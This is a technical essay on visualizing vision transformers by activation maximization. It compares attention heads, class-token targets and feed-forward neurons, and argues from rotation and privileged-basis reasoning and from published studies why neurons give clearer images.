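Pan and colleagues also leave out the biases because a bias doesn't depend on the image, but the dot product of the query bias $b_Q$ with a key does. This term raises the scores of certain keys for every query, and the softmax doesn't cancel it. It adds one more direction to each head, $W_K b_Q^\top$, which might be the easiest target in the query-key half of the layer because it involves only one patch and $M$ doesn't change it. The term might also contribute to the attention that the class token receives.

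Some modes are bad targets because they respond to position. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the same decomposition after splitting each token's vector into an overall average, an average for its position, and a remainder treated as content. On 5,000 ImageNet images, content was involved in most of the interaction in both a supervised ViT-B/16 and DINOv2. But individual modes specialized, and some dealt almost purely with position. Like the position features described earlier, these modes would probably give noise, so checking for them before optimizing could show which modes to skip. Weak modes are worth checking too, because they increasingly carry content in the deeper layers of DINOv2.

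### What a head adds to the output

The value half of a head offers a target that is easier to interpret, because the result lands in the residual stream, where some directions have a known meaning. Taking the class token as the receiver, the head's output along a fixed direction $w$ is

$$a_w(x) = \sum_j A_{\mathrm{cls},j}\, c_j, \qquad c_j = (h_j W_V W_O) \cdot w.$$

In a classifier, $w$ can be the weights of one class logit. In CLIP, $w$ can come from a caption, since CLIP maps images and text into one shared space. In both cases, $M$ cancels out.

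Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) developed the caption version in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. They first measured which layers affect CLIP's output directly, without going through later layers. Replacing the direct contributions of all the feed-forward layers with their averages lowered ViT-L's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%, and the early attention layers also had little direct effect. Most of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers, which contain 64 heads.

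The TextSpan algorithm then labels each head. It starts with 3,498 short descriptions and picks the one whose direction captures the most variation in the head's output across images. It removes that direction from the outputs and from the remaining descriptions, then repeats. With 60 descriptions per head, keeping only the labeled directions gave 72.77% accuracy. For some heads, the top descriptions share a theme. One head's list includes "a semicircular arch", "an isosceles triangle" and "an oval", and other heads seem to specialize in colors, counting, textures or places.

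An experiment on the Waterbirds dataset supports the labels. The backgrounds in these bird photographs often mislead the model, since a seabird may appear in a forest. Gandelsman and colleagues took the heads labeled as dealing with location and replaced their contributions with their averages. This raised ViT-L's accuracy on the worst-affected group from 47.7% to 72.9%, while the best of five trials that removed ten random heads reached 57.7%. The gain was much smaller for the larger ViT-H, from 37.2% to 43.3%.

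To illustrate a head, Gandelsman and colleagues retrieve the photographs with the highest $a_w$. They don't optimize images to maximize $a_w$, although it is technically possible. Optimizing an image for the shape head with the caption "an isosceles triangle" would provide a label fixed in advance, which a feed-forward neuron lacks, so people could check whether the image matches it.

A match would still be weak evidence about the head's role. A head that specializes in color also has some output along the "triangle" direction, and gradient ascent will find an image that increases it. The comparison should include heads without that label, to see whether the images optimized for them show worse triangles.

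The ascent can raise $a_w$ in two ways. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial a_w}{\partial x} = \sum_j A_{\mathrm{cls},j} \frac{\partial c_j}{\partial x} + \sum_j c_j \frac{\partial A_{\mathrm{cls},j}}{\partial x}.$$

The first sum changes the content of patches that already receive attention. The second moves attention to patches whose $c_j$ is already high. Suppose one patch has $c_j = 10$ and an attention weight of 1%, so it contributes 0.1. Raising the weight to 50% increases the contribution to 5 without changing $c_j$. The image may then show what attracts attention, and a reader could mistake it for what the head transfers. Holding the attention weights constant during the ascent would separate the two.

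Repetition should be less of a problem than it is for feed-forward neurons. The attention weights sum to one, so the output is a weighted average. An image with $c_j = 10$ at all 197 tokens gives 10, and so does an image with $c_j = 10$ at one patch that gets all the attention.

A whole head may still be too coarse a unit to visualize. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) notes that a CLIP model has few heads compared with the number of concepts it learns, so each head encodes several. Gandelsman and colleagues also found that many heads have no clear theme. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) therefore split each head with a singular value decomposition of $W_V W_O$. Each of the 64 terms pairs a direction that the head reads from a token with a direction that it writes to the residual stream. They describe these directions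 with small sets of related captions, without running the model on any images. For the strongest writing direction of one head in CLIP's ViT-L/14, the captions describe shades of red, and for that of another head, they describe winter scenes.

The reading direction looks like a promising target for activation maximization. It is a fixed direction in the normalized token vectors, so it needs no attention weights or second patch, and it can be summed over patches like the directions in the previous section. The resulting image would show what the head picks up from the patches it attends to. Gentile and colleagues use only text and weights, so it is unclear whether these images would be legible.

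For classifiers without a text encoder, the class logits provide only one direction per class. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) extends the text approach to other models. The basic decomposition is simple for a plain ViT, but it doesn't apply directly to designs that restrict attention to windows or grids.

### What researchers use instead

Attention maps are by far the most common way to examine heads. They show where a head attends in real images, including patterns that don't depend on the content. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes heads in which every patch attends to itself, whatever the image. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) averages each head's maps over the ImageNet validation images and finds that the heads of a standard DINOv2 mostly concentrate on the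 center. An image optimized for such a head would not show this.

Joint query-key embeddings show a head's behavior across many patches at once. Yeh and colleagues plot the queries and keys from several images in one space, arranged so that nearby queries and keys usually have high attention scores. In a ViT with 32-pixel patches, they found one head that groups patches by hue and another that groups them by brightness. An image optimized for the hue head would show one color at most, so a reader might mistake the head for a detector of a single color, such as red.

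The bi-orthogonal decomposition also shows whether two patches interact because of what they contain, where they are, or both. Neither an attention map nor an optimized image can separate the effects of content and position.

*Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Diffusion Steering Lens, which turns a head's contribution for one photograph into a picture. The method exaggerates the difference between the head's output on the photograph and on random noise, keeps all later contributions at their values for the noise, and passes the result to an image generator. The picture shows what the head contributed for that photograph, whereas activation maximization shows an input that the head may never receive. But the generator was trained to make realistic images, so a sharp picture is only weak evidence that the head's own signal is clear.

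## What does the class token show?

A ViT starts with the same class token for every image, so any information the token later contains about the image must have come from the patch tokens through attention. In many classifiers, the final layer also uses only this token, which makes it an obvious candidate for visualization. But "an image of the class token" can refer to three different targets.

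### Three targets at the same token

| Target | Quantity to maximize | What the image should show |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neuron, read at the class token | $h_{\mathrm{cls},i}(x)$ in a chosen block | What makes this neuron fire on the gathered information |
| Coordinate or direction of the class token's vector | $w \cdot z_{\mathrm{cls}}(x)$ after a chosen block | What raises the gathered information along $w$ |
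| Class logit | $E_c \cdot \mathrm{LN}\big(z^{(12)}_{\mathrm{cls}}(x)\big)$ | What the classifier counts as class $c$ |

Here $E_c$ holds the classifier's weights for class $c$. CLIP has no fixed classes, but it turns the final class token into an image embedding, and the similarity between that embedding and a caption's embedding can replace the logit.

The first target uses the same neurons as the images in earlier sections but reads them at a different token. The second requires choosing a direction, which is also a problem for the residual stream, and the latents in *SALVE* are targets of this kind. The third has a label, so people can check the image against it, and *VITAL* (2025) shows that a class image for a ViT can be quite clear.

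In all three cases, the gradient can reach the pixels only through attention. In block 1, the normalized class token is constant, so its query is too. A patch's pixels can change the average that a head passes to the class token only by changing that patch's key or value. Later blocks add more such averages, taken from patch tokens that have already mixed with one another. A patch token is different because its own pixels also reach it through the skip connections.

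When the target is a feed-forward neuron's activation at the class token, the ascent stalls more easily than with a sum over patches, because the neuron has only one chance to be in GELU's active range instead of 196. Targeting the value before GELU avoids this problem. The total variation weight also needs lowering, as it does for the mean.

### Class-token images from the first layer

Ottlik visualized feed-forward neurons at the class token in the first layer of DeiT-S/16. The images show general textures and odd neon patterns, often with black or white corners. Images from the same layer at the top-left patch showed a small ball in the corner, but Ottlik describes nothing like that for the class token. When Ottlik also rewarded the optimizer for producing varied images, the ball at the patch changed a great deal, but different neurons at the class token still gave similar patterns.

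The averaging in attention may explain this. All 1,536 neurons in that layer receive the same vector, a constant plus averages from six heads. Averaging keeps what the patches contain but loses most of the information about where they were. The best image for a neuron is therefore likely to be a texture that covers the whole frame, and neurons that depend on the same heads should respond most strongly to similar textures.

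The image also has little influence on the class token in the early blocks. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu and colleagues compared the length of the vector that the skip connection carries forward with the length of what each layer adds. In the first half of a ViT-B/16, the skip connection dominated for the class token, while the layers contributed more to the patch tokens. In the second half, the pattern reversed. The class token starts out identical for every image, so it must still be largely the same across images in the early blocks. Some neurons may stay off at that token whatever the image shows.

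### Where does global information gather?

Ghiasi and colleagues suspected that the class token does little until the last block, and tested this on ViT-B/16. They ran the first 11 blocks with only patch tokens, then inserted a class token at block 12. This token was the same for every image because they had computed it by running it through the network without patches. It therefore had only one attention layer in which to collect the information the classifier needed.

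The second experiment left the network intact and applied the classifier to one patch token at a time. Neither experiment involved retraining.

| What the classifier read | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Class token, normal network | 84.20% | 97.16% |
| Class token, cut off until the last block | 78.61% | 94.18% |
| One patch token, average over positions | 75.75% | 90.99% |
| One patch token, best position | 80.16% | 95.65% |

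The network kept 93% of its top-1 accuracy without a class token in the first 11 blocks. The 5.6-point drop could mean that the early class token gathers something useful, but it could also occur because the network wasn't trained on such inputs. The experiment shows that the early class token is mostly unnecessary, but doesn't show that it contains no information.

Training results support this. *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2021) compares versions of DeiT-S trained with the class token inserted at different depths. Accuracy was 79.9% with the token present from the start, 80.0% when it was inserted at layer 2, 4 or 8, and 80.5% at layer 10. These differences are small, but inserting the token later did not reduce accuracy in these networks.

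*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) measured the information more directly by training linear classifiers on the tokens of CLIP's ViT-L/14. The class token did worse than ordinary patch tokens in the middle layers and overtook them only in the final layers.

Chatzoudis and colleagues found what looks like the opposite in CLIP's ViT-B/16. They approximated the output of the last feed-forward layer as a sum of contributions from sparse features in each layer. For patch tokens, most of the sum came from the last layer's features. For the class token, several early layers contributed at least as much as the last one, and they concluded that the token accumulates meaning over many layers.

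There may be a less interesting explanation. The formula has no constant term, so the features must also account for the part of the output that is the same for every image. The early class token barely varies between images, so it can easily provide that part. In ViT-B/32, removing the contribution of the highest-scoring layer at the class token lowered accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet from 80.54% to 74.86%, but losing a constant could also cause this drop. Subtracting the average output before computing the scores would help separate the two explanations.

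The evidence favors applying activation maximization to patch tokens in the early and middle blocks of a base-size model. An objective at the class token in those blocks is likely to capture little. Any image it produces will show what has reached the token so far, which may be only a small part of what the block computes.

### Is the last block a pooling layer?

Ghiasi and colleagues infer that the last block behaves like a learned version of average pooling, the step in which many convolutional networks average their final grid into one vector. Because attention uses the same learned weights for every token, if the last block learns to collect global information into the class token, the patch tokens will probably collect much of it too. This would explain why a classifier can classify the image from almost any patch token and why the shopping-cart neuron's activation map is nearly uniform.

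They go further and state that all tokens then hold roughly identical information, which is too strong. The class token still scores more than eight points higher than the average patch. Two tokens can also hold the same information about the class and differ in everything else.

Raghu and colleagues reported strong localization even in the final block. They measured how similarly a token and an input patch represent a set of images. Interior tokens were most similar to their own patches, while edge tokens also resembled other edge patches. They also trained a separate classifier on each patch token of a ViT-B/32, using ten images per class, and these classifiers did poorly.

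The similarity result is compatible with the pooling result. Suppose the final vector of patch token $p$ is

$$z_p = l_p + \alpha g,$$

where $l_p$ describes the patch and $g$ is global information shared by all tokens. The token will resemble its own patch most, because only $l_p$ differs between positions. But if $l_p$ lies mostly in directions that the classifier ignores, the classifier will read $g$ and give nearly the same answer at every patch. One group looked for $l_p$ and the other for $g$.

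The poor accuracy of the single-token classifiers is harder to reconcile with 75.75%. Ten images per class may be too few for a classifier to learn which directions to ignore, whereas Ghiasi and colleagues used one that had already learned to ignore them. The models also differed, since Raghu and colleagues mostly studied networks trained on JFT-300M, a much larger dataset than ImageNet.

Schaffer and colleagues built a ViT by hand that suggests why models might differ. In it, a weight $\alpha$ scales the pooled information, much as in the formula above. The class token's logits are the same for every nonzero $\alpha$, because that token has no patch content to combine with $g$. At a patch token, $\alpha$ sets the weight of the pooled information relative to the patch's own content. Training that uses only the class token's output therefore doesn't have to fix this relative weight, so two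 equally accurate models can have quite different patch tokens. The single-patch test is worth repeating on any model before visualizing its last block, and it takes only one pass over a set of labeled photographs.

### Projecting tokens into class space

The single-patch test also works before the last block. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) multiplies the tokens leaving every block by the classifier's weight matrix $E$. This gives each token a score for every class, as if the network had ended there. The paper then converts the correct class's rank into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means first place. With 1,000 classes, eleventh place still gives 0.99, so the average can be high even when the top-ranked class is often wrong.

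The averages rose with depth for both class and patch tokens, and patch tokens varied more. After the last block of ViT-B/16, the correct class ranked first for 67.04% of patch tokens.

Vilas and colleagues then cut parts of the attention in a ViT-B/32 to find out where this information comes from. When patches could not attend to one another, the share of patch tokens that ranked the correct class first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%. Cutting the attention between the patches and the class token instead did not change the share.

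That second result bears on the claim in *FlowCut* (2025), a paper on making vision-language models more efficient, that the class token relays information between distant patches in shallow layers. *FlowCut* bases this claim on where tokens attend, but attention alone doesn't show that the information matters. In the ViT-B/32, patches could identify the class without the relay, though other models may use it more.

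Patches that show the object identified the class earlier than background patches did, but many background patches eventually identified it too. When the researchers removed all the object's tokens from the input, the correct class still ranked first at 38.68% of the background tokens, down from 56.24%. Scenery alone can therefore raise a class logit, and a class image that includes water around a boat may accurately show what the classifier uses.

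The projection can also label individual neurons without using any image. A feed-forward neuron with activation $h_i$ adds $h_i o_i$ to the token's vector, where $o_i$ is its row of the second weight matrix. The product $E o_i$ lists the classes that the neuron directly promotes. Vilas and colleagues found that neurons in deep feed-forward layers often promote groups of related classes. If an image optimized for a neuron seems to show a shopping cart, a researcher can check whether "shopping cart" is near the top of that neuron's list. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* labels autoencoder latents in a similar way and reports that the labels are especially informative in late layers.

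Early layers are a poor fit for this method because they may store class information in directions that the final classifier doesn't use. Linear classifiers trained on each layer can detect more of it. However, Vilas and colleagues found that these classifiers' scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered to the network's decision, so the network may never use the extra information.

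### Which token to read in the last two blocks

In most of the classifiers that Vilas and colleagues studied, the feed-forward layers had their strongest effect on the predicted class just before the last block. This fits how information reaches the classifier, because block 11 is the last block whose patch outputs the class token can attend to. It therefore still makes sense to sum over patches for a neuron in block 11, and to use the class token instead only in block 12.

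There is another reason to leave the class token out of a sum over patches. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues, 2026) found that the normalization before attention pushes class and patch tokens apart, until their similarity is close to zero or negative. This is possible because the two kinds of token use different coordinates. In one DINOv2 model, a late coordinate was large at the patches and almost absent at the class token, so an image for that coordinate at the patches would reveal very little about the class token.

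### Models that average the patches or add registers

These rules change when the classifier reads something else. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) lists Swin and CPVT among the designs that average their patch tokens. As Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, points out, a linear classifier applied to an average gives the average of the individual scores:

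$$E_c \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_p z_p\Big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p E_c \cdot z_p.$$

Every final patch token now affects the logit, so the last block's feed-forward neurons are reasonable targets at the patch positions. The logit becomes a mean over tokens, so images that maximize it should tend to be repetitive, for the same reason that images for a summed neuron are.

The formula also gives a new target, the class score at one patch, but the resulting image may not show the object at that patch. Karjauv found that Swin predicted the correct class in at least one background region in 89.2% of ImageNet images. When the object was covered, the figure fell to 35.8%. Much of the class information in the background evidently came from the object, so gradient ascent could raise the score at one patch by drawing the object somewhere else.

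DINOv2 has a class token, but its training also applies a separate loss to the patch tokens, so their final outputs matter even though an image classifier may ignore them.

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, compared the class token at each layer of DINOv2 models with its final version. In the small, base and large models, it changed sharply at the very last layer. In the giant model, it changed gradually and was already very similar to its final version one layer before the end. Visualizing the class token somewhat before the last block is therefore more promising in the giant model than in the smaller ones.

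Information from the patches can also reach the class token through registers. Lappe and Giese restricted the last attention layer so that the class token could read only patches or only registers. Patches alone almost reproduced the normal output in the small and base models, but registers alone came closer than patches in the giant model. In a model like the giant one, the gradient of a class-token target still has to pass through patch tokens to reach the pixels, but much of it goes through the registers first. A map of the class token's attention to the patches in the last layer would miss that route, so it is a poor way to check which parts of an optimized image raised the target.

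## Why do feed-forward neurons give clearer images?

Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the difference to width. The feed-forward layer of ViT-B/16 has 3,072 neurons per token, and they suggest that this leaves room for features to separate, whereas features have to mix when there are only 768 numbers. At least three other explanations fit the same images. GELU acts on each neuron separately, which could tie features to individual neurons. Each neuron may be off for most inputs and so respond to a narrower range of things. Finally, the feed-forward layer processes each token on its own.

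The published comparison can't decide between most of these, because the feed-forward layer differs from the failed targets in several ways at once.

| Target | Numbers per token | Does a nonlinearity act on each one separately? | Does GELU switch it off for some inputs? | Does this step mix tokens? | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to attention | 768 | No | No | No | Roughly meaningful early, tangled late |
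| Queries, keys, values | 768 each | No | No | No | High-frequency noise |
| Feed-forward neurons after GELU | 3,072 | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly legible |

Token-wise computation is the weakest explanation, because the network also computes each query from a single token's vector, and queries still give noise. It may help explain why neurons would do better than head outputs, which average over tokens, but it can't explain the failures in the table. The neurons' later position in the block is also a weak explanation, because queries in deep blocks come after more layers than neurons in early blocks and still look like noise.

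Three properties always occur together in the table: the layer is wide, GELU acts on each neuron separately, and a neuron can be off. Telling which of them makes the images clearer therefore requires other evidence.

### Does width matter by itself?

Before GELU, the value of neuron $i$ at one token is

$$u_i = h \cdot w_i + b_i,$$

where $h$ is the token's normalized vector of 768 numbers, $w_i$ is a learned vector of the same length and $b_i$ is a constant. The layer computes all 3,072 values from the same 768 numbers, so they can't contain more information than $h$ does. Since $b_i$ has no effect on the gradient, maximizing a neuron before GELU is the same as maximizing the direction $w_i$ in the normalized residual stream. A query coordinate is also a direction in a normalized copy of the stream, taken half a block earlier.

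The feed-forward layer starts from a space no larger than the failed targets do, but it has 3,072 learned directions, which can overlap. The stream's 768 coordinate axes are perpendicular and are not learned. The extra width could still help by letting each direction specialize, but the number of directions may matter less than how training arrives at them.

Narrower layers can have interpretable units. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) studied a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, that was trained to recognize scenes. Raters compared its units with descriptions that people had written for an earlier study. They agreed with the description for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer and 57 of the 96 units in the first. So 768 numbers are not inherently too few for interpretable units. But AlexNet is a much weaker model than ViT-B/16 and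 may have fewer features to store.

Bau and colleagues also widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768. Many more units then matched a visual concept, and the layer covered more distinct concepts. At 1,024 and 2,048 units, the number of distinct concepts hardly rose further. This gives the width explanation limited support. But they also replaced the fully connected layers that followed with an average of each unit over the image, so width wasn't the only change. And because a wider layer has more chances to match a concept, the counts could rise even if its typical unit were no clearer.

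The gallery in the study by Ghiasi and colleagues includes feed-forward images from DeiT-Tiny, which has 192 numbers per token and a hidden layer four times as wide. That hidden layer has 768 neurons, the same as the number of coordinates that failed in ViT-B/16, though they don't discuss this comparison. They present the gallery as evidence that their method works across models, so they evidently regarded these images as successes. A smaller model may also represent fewer features, so its neurons could be about as crowded as those in a larger model. Still, the result counts against any explanation that 768 is simply too small.

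### Which axes can be rotated?

A set of axes is a privileged basis if the architecture or training makes those axes special. A simple test is to rotate the axes and see whether the neighboring weights can be adjusted to cancel the rotation.

In the residual stream they can. Let $z$ be a token's vector, written as a row, and let $R$ be a rotation, so that $RR^\top$ is the identity. Multiply everything that writes to the stream by $R$: the embeddings, the attention outputs and the feed-forward outputs. Multiply every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream by $R^\top$ on the left. Then

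$$(z + \Delta)R = zR + \Delta R, \qquad (zR)(R^\top W) = zW.$$

The skip connections still add up correctly, and every layer receives the same numbers as before, so the network gives the same output for every image. But the first coordinate of its stream is now a mixture of all 768 old ones. The coordinates of queries, keys and values can be mixed in a similar way inside each head without changing the output.

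Layer normalization slightly restricts the choice of $R$. Its learned scale and shift don't add a restriction, because the next matrix can absorb them. Dividing by the standard deviation still allows rotations, which preserve lengths, but rules out the stretching that queries and keys allow. Subtracting the average of the 768 coordinates removes the component along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, so $R$ has to leave that direction in place. It can rotate the other 767 dimensions freely, which takes 293,761 independent numbers to specify, compared with 294,528 for an unrestricted rotation.

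The same trick fails in the hidden layer of the feed-forward block. To hide a rotation $Q$ there, the network would have to undo it after GELU, which requires

$$\mathrm{GELU}(uQ) = \mathrm{GELU}(u)\,Q \quad \text{for every } u.$$

If two neurons have $u = (2, -2)$, rotating $u$ clockwise by 45 degrees gives $(0, -2.83)$, which GELU turns into about $(0, -0.01)$. Applying GELU first gives about $(1.95, -0.05)$, which the same rotation turns into about $(1.35, -1.41)$. The results differ, so the rotated network would compute something else.

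More generally, a rotation or reflection $Q$ can work for GELU only if it reorders the hidden neurons without mixing them. For large inputs GELU behaves like ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, so any $Q$ that works for GELU must also work for ReLU. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) shows that $Q$ then can't have negative entries, because ReLU never outputs a negative number. The only rotations or reflections without negative entries are those that reorder the coordinates.

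The values before and after GELU use the same axes, so those axes are privileged for both sets, even though only the second has passed through the nonlinearity.

Rotating the residual stream $z$ by $R$, and the neuron's input weights $w_i$ to match, leaves the neuron's image unchanged. The neuron's input is still $(zR)(R^\top w_i) = z w_i$, so every pixel receives the same gradient as before. The image for a residual coordinate does change, because that coordinate is now a mixture of the original ones.

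### Two features on the diagonal

A small case shows what maximizing an arbitrary coordinate does to the image. Suppose a stream has only two coordinates, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and stores fur along $(1, 1)/\sqrt 2$ and wheels along $(1, -1)/\sqrt 2$. An image with an amount $a$ of fur and $b$ of wheels then gives

$$z_1 = \frac{a + b}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{a - b}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The amounts can't be negative, and $a^2 + b^2$ can't exceed 100, a limit that stands in for an image prior. The last column of the table shows a neuron whose input weights point along the fur direction.

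| Image | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Fur neuron, before GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only fur, $a = 10$ | 7.07 | 7.07 | 10 |
| Only wheels, $b = 10$ | 7.07 | −7.07 | 0 |
| Equal mixture, $a = b = 7.07$ | 10 | 0 | 7.07 |

Maximizing $z_1$ gives a mixture of fur and wheels. Maximizing $z_2$ gives pure fur, and minimizing it gives pure wheels. Someone who only maximized $z_2$ would see a clear image and might call the coordinate a fur detector, although it responds just as strongly to wheels in the negative direction. A clear image therefore does not prove that a coordinate carries a single feature, which may matter for the published images of residual coordinates that look clear. The neuron avoids this problem because its weights can point along the fur direction, wherever that direction lies.

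The mixing gets much worse with more features. If $k$ features raise a coordinate equally, an image of one feature alone scores $10/\sqrt k$ under the same limit, while an even blend of all $k$ scores 10, which is $\sqrt k$ times as high. With 768 perpendicular features spread evenly over 768 coordinates, about half of them, or 384, would raise any given coordinate. An even blend of those 384 would score almost 20 times as high as an image of any one of them. As with query coordinates, no photograph looks like such a blend, so the ascent may end in something close to noise.

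The factor of 20 is only a rough guide, because real features overlap and don't spread evenly, and because a total variation penalty doesn't cap the sum of squares.

### Rotation tests on trained networks

The algebra shows only that the hidden axes are special to the computation. The best evidence that they are also meaningful to people comes from convolutional networks.

*Network Dissection* compared the activation maps of AlexNet's units with labeled regions for 1,197 visual concepts. A unit counted as a detector if its most active regions overlapped a concept's labeled regions by more than a set amount. Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer and repeated the count. The rotated units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. Rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo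 it, so the drop shows that the concepts were much easier to find in the original units than along random directions.

This is direct evidence for privileged axes in AlexNet, which uses ReLU. However, a rotated unit is a weighted sum of 256 others, so it is rarely near zero. The rotation removes both sparse firing and the original axes, so the test can't show which loss caused the result.

Another result in the same paper shows that a separate nonlinearity for each unit isn't enough. Adding batch normalization to AlexNet while keeping its ReLUs left accuracy at about 50% but significantly lowered the number of concepts its units matched. Batch normalization rescales each unit using its values over a batch of images, and Bau and colleagues suspect it lets the axes rotate more easily during training.

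Kapoor and colleagues tested whether the same axes appear when an architecture is trained twice from different random starts. They paired each unit in one copy with a unit in the other and scored each layer by how well the pairs correlated across images. If the axes were arbitrary, rotating one copy's activations wouldn't change the score. In ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the layers scored between 0.202 and 0.721 before rotation and between 0.154 and 0.581 after. In ViT-B/16, rotation made no reliable difference.

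Kapoor and colleagues' choice of site explains this result better than their suggestion that GELU leaves a transformer more freedom to rotate than ReLU would, which the argument above rules out for the hidden layer. They measured only the class token's vector at each layer. That vector is part of the residual stream, where the algebra predicts arbitrary axes, so the result is less of a problem for the privileged-basis explanation than it looks. The test is especially weak in the early blocks, where the class token hardly varies between images.

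Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, reinterpret the result in the same way and support their reading with theorems about when two networks must share axes. Their argument for a feed-forward layer with ReLU goes roughly as follows:

1. Take two networks trained on the same task, and suppose that a linear map (plus a constant) relates the inputs of their feed-forward layers. Suppose another such map relates the outputs.
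2. Each ReLU neuron bends the layer's output at the inputs where its value crosses zero.
3. A linear map can't remove a bend or move it elsewhere, so the second network must bend at the matching inputs.
4. It therefore needs a neuron that measures the same thing, up to a change of scale.

For attention, their theorem matches whole heads by attention pattern and output, but not single coordinates of queries, keys or values. For the residual stream, they prove a negative result similar to the rotation argument above. This fits the published images well, since feed-forward neurons are the only single coordinates of these that are identified by the theory.

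The theorems guarantee a complete match only if the networks solve the task without spare neurons. Otherwise, the guaranteed share of matching neurons is the number the task requires divided by the width of the layer. Yamins and Nayebi guess that this share is moderate or high in real networks, but they don't measure it. They prove the results for ReLU and softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, and expect GELU to behave similarly. The theorems also assume that the two networks are linearly related, which is only approximately true in practice, but the paper includes versions that tolerate some error.

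Most importantly for visualization, neurons that match across networks may not be interpretable. Two networks could share a neuron that responds to the same odd mixture of features. The theory explains why a neuron's axis isn't arbitrary, but the claim that such axes produce legible images still rests on evidence like that from AlexNet.

One could test the prediction directly in ViTs by applying Kapoor and colleagues' procedure to the 3,072 hidden neurons at the patch tokens and checking whether rotation now lowers the score.

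### Are residual coordinates completely arbitrary?

The rotation argument shows that the architecture gives the residual axes almost no special role, but training may still give them one. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found clear signs of this in a 200-million-parameter language model. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 residual coordinates reached extreme values. If features lay along random directions, they would spread over all the coordinates and rarely produce such values in just a few. Randomly rotating the same activations made the pattern disappear.

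The researchers then looked for the cause of the extreme values. Replacing layer normalization with a version that treats all directions alike didn't remove them. Numerical rounding didn't seem to explain them either, since rotating a finished model hardly changed its performance. The researchers also trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers. The extreme values appeared in the axes the layers computed in and vanished from the stream itself, while the model performed as well as before.

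They mainly suspect that Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, makes the residual axes special because it treats each weight separately. A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, uses a thought experiment to explain how Adam differs from plain gradient descent. If you rotate a network's parameters, train it, and undo the rotation, gradient descent gives the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. Researchers usually train ViTs with Adam or a similar optimizer, so ViTs' residual axes could become special in the same way.

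However, a special axis is not always a good target for visualization. For example, a coordinate with a few huge values may reflect the high-norm tokens described earlier and have little to do with any visual concept.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compares the original axes of 12 language models with randomly rotated ones. The researchers matched each coordinate of one model to the most similar coordinate of another, using some sentences to find the match and others to score it. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small drop that occurred in all 12 pairs of models. The original axes also matched human brain activity and linguistic features better than random axes did. The researchers call the original axes "partially canonical" because the best rotation they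 could find did better still.

Other evidence suggests that transformers don't depend on any particular residual axes. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained small language models with a fixed rotation inserted partway through the residual stream. Across 25 runs with 13 different rotations, the models reached the same quality. So the preference that de Varda and colleagues detected may be an unnecessary side effect of training.

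There is less evidence from vision models. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) averaged the patch tokens in each layer of several ViTs and tried to match the models to one another. Allowing a rotation improved the matches, but this is only weak evidence that the axes are arbitrary, because a method with more freedom will usually fit better. A better test would compare the original axes with random ones, as in the language study.

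If ViTs resemble language models in this respect, residual coordinates should give slightly better images than random directions but worse images than well-chosen directions. Some residual images could then be legible even though the coordinates are not good targets in general.

### Does it help that neurons are often off?

Sparse firing could make a neuron more specific. Suppose a neuron's values before GELU follow a bell curve across the patches of many photographs, with a mean two standard deviations below zero. The neuron is then positive on about 2.3% of patches, whereas a coordinate centered on zero is positive on half.

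But rarity on its own doesn't decide which input gives the highest value. GELU preserves the order of all values above about −0.75, so the patch that activates a neuron most before GELU also activates it most after GELU. If sparse firing improves the image, it has to do so in some other way. One possibility is the ascent itself, where GELU removes the gradient from tokens at which the neuron is strongly negative. Another is training. The gradient for the neuron's weights is

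$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \sum_p \delta_{p,i}\, \mathrm{GELU}'(u_{p,i})\, h_p,$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $\delta_{p,i}$ is the gradient that arrives at the neuron's output for token $p$. Patches on which the neuron is far below zero contribute almost nothing. Training therefore fits $w_i$ mainly to the patches that switch the neuron on, and if those have something in common, the direction can become more specific to it. The weights for queries and keys have no such filter.

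Sparse firing and privileged axes are therefore related. A ReLU neuron that is on for every input passes its input through unchanged, so it behaves like an ordinary linear coordinate, and the theorem of Yamins and Nayebi excludes it. GELU gives a neuron a privileged axis only if the neuron's inputs reach the curved part of the function.

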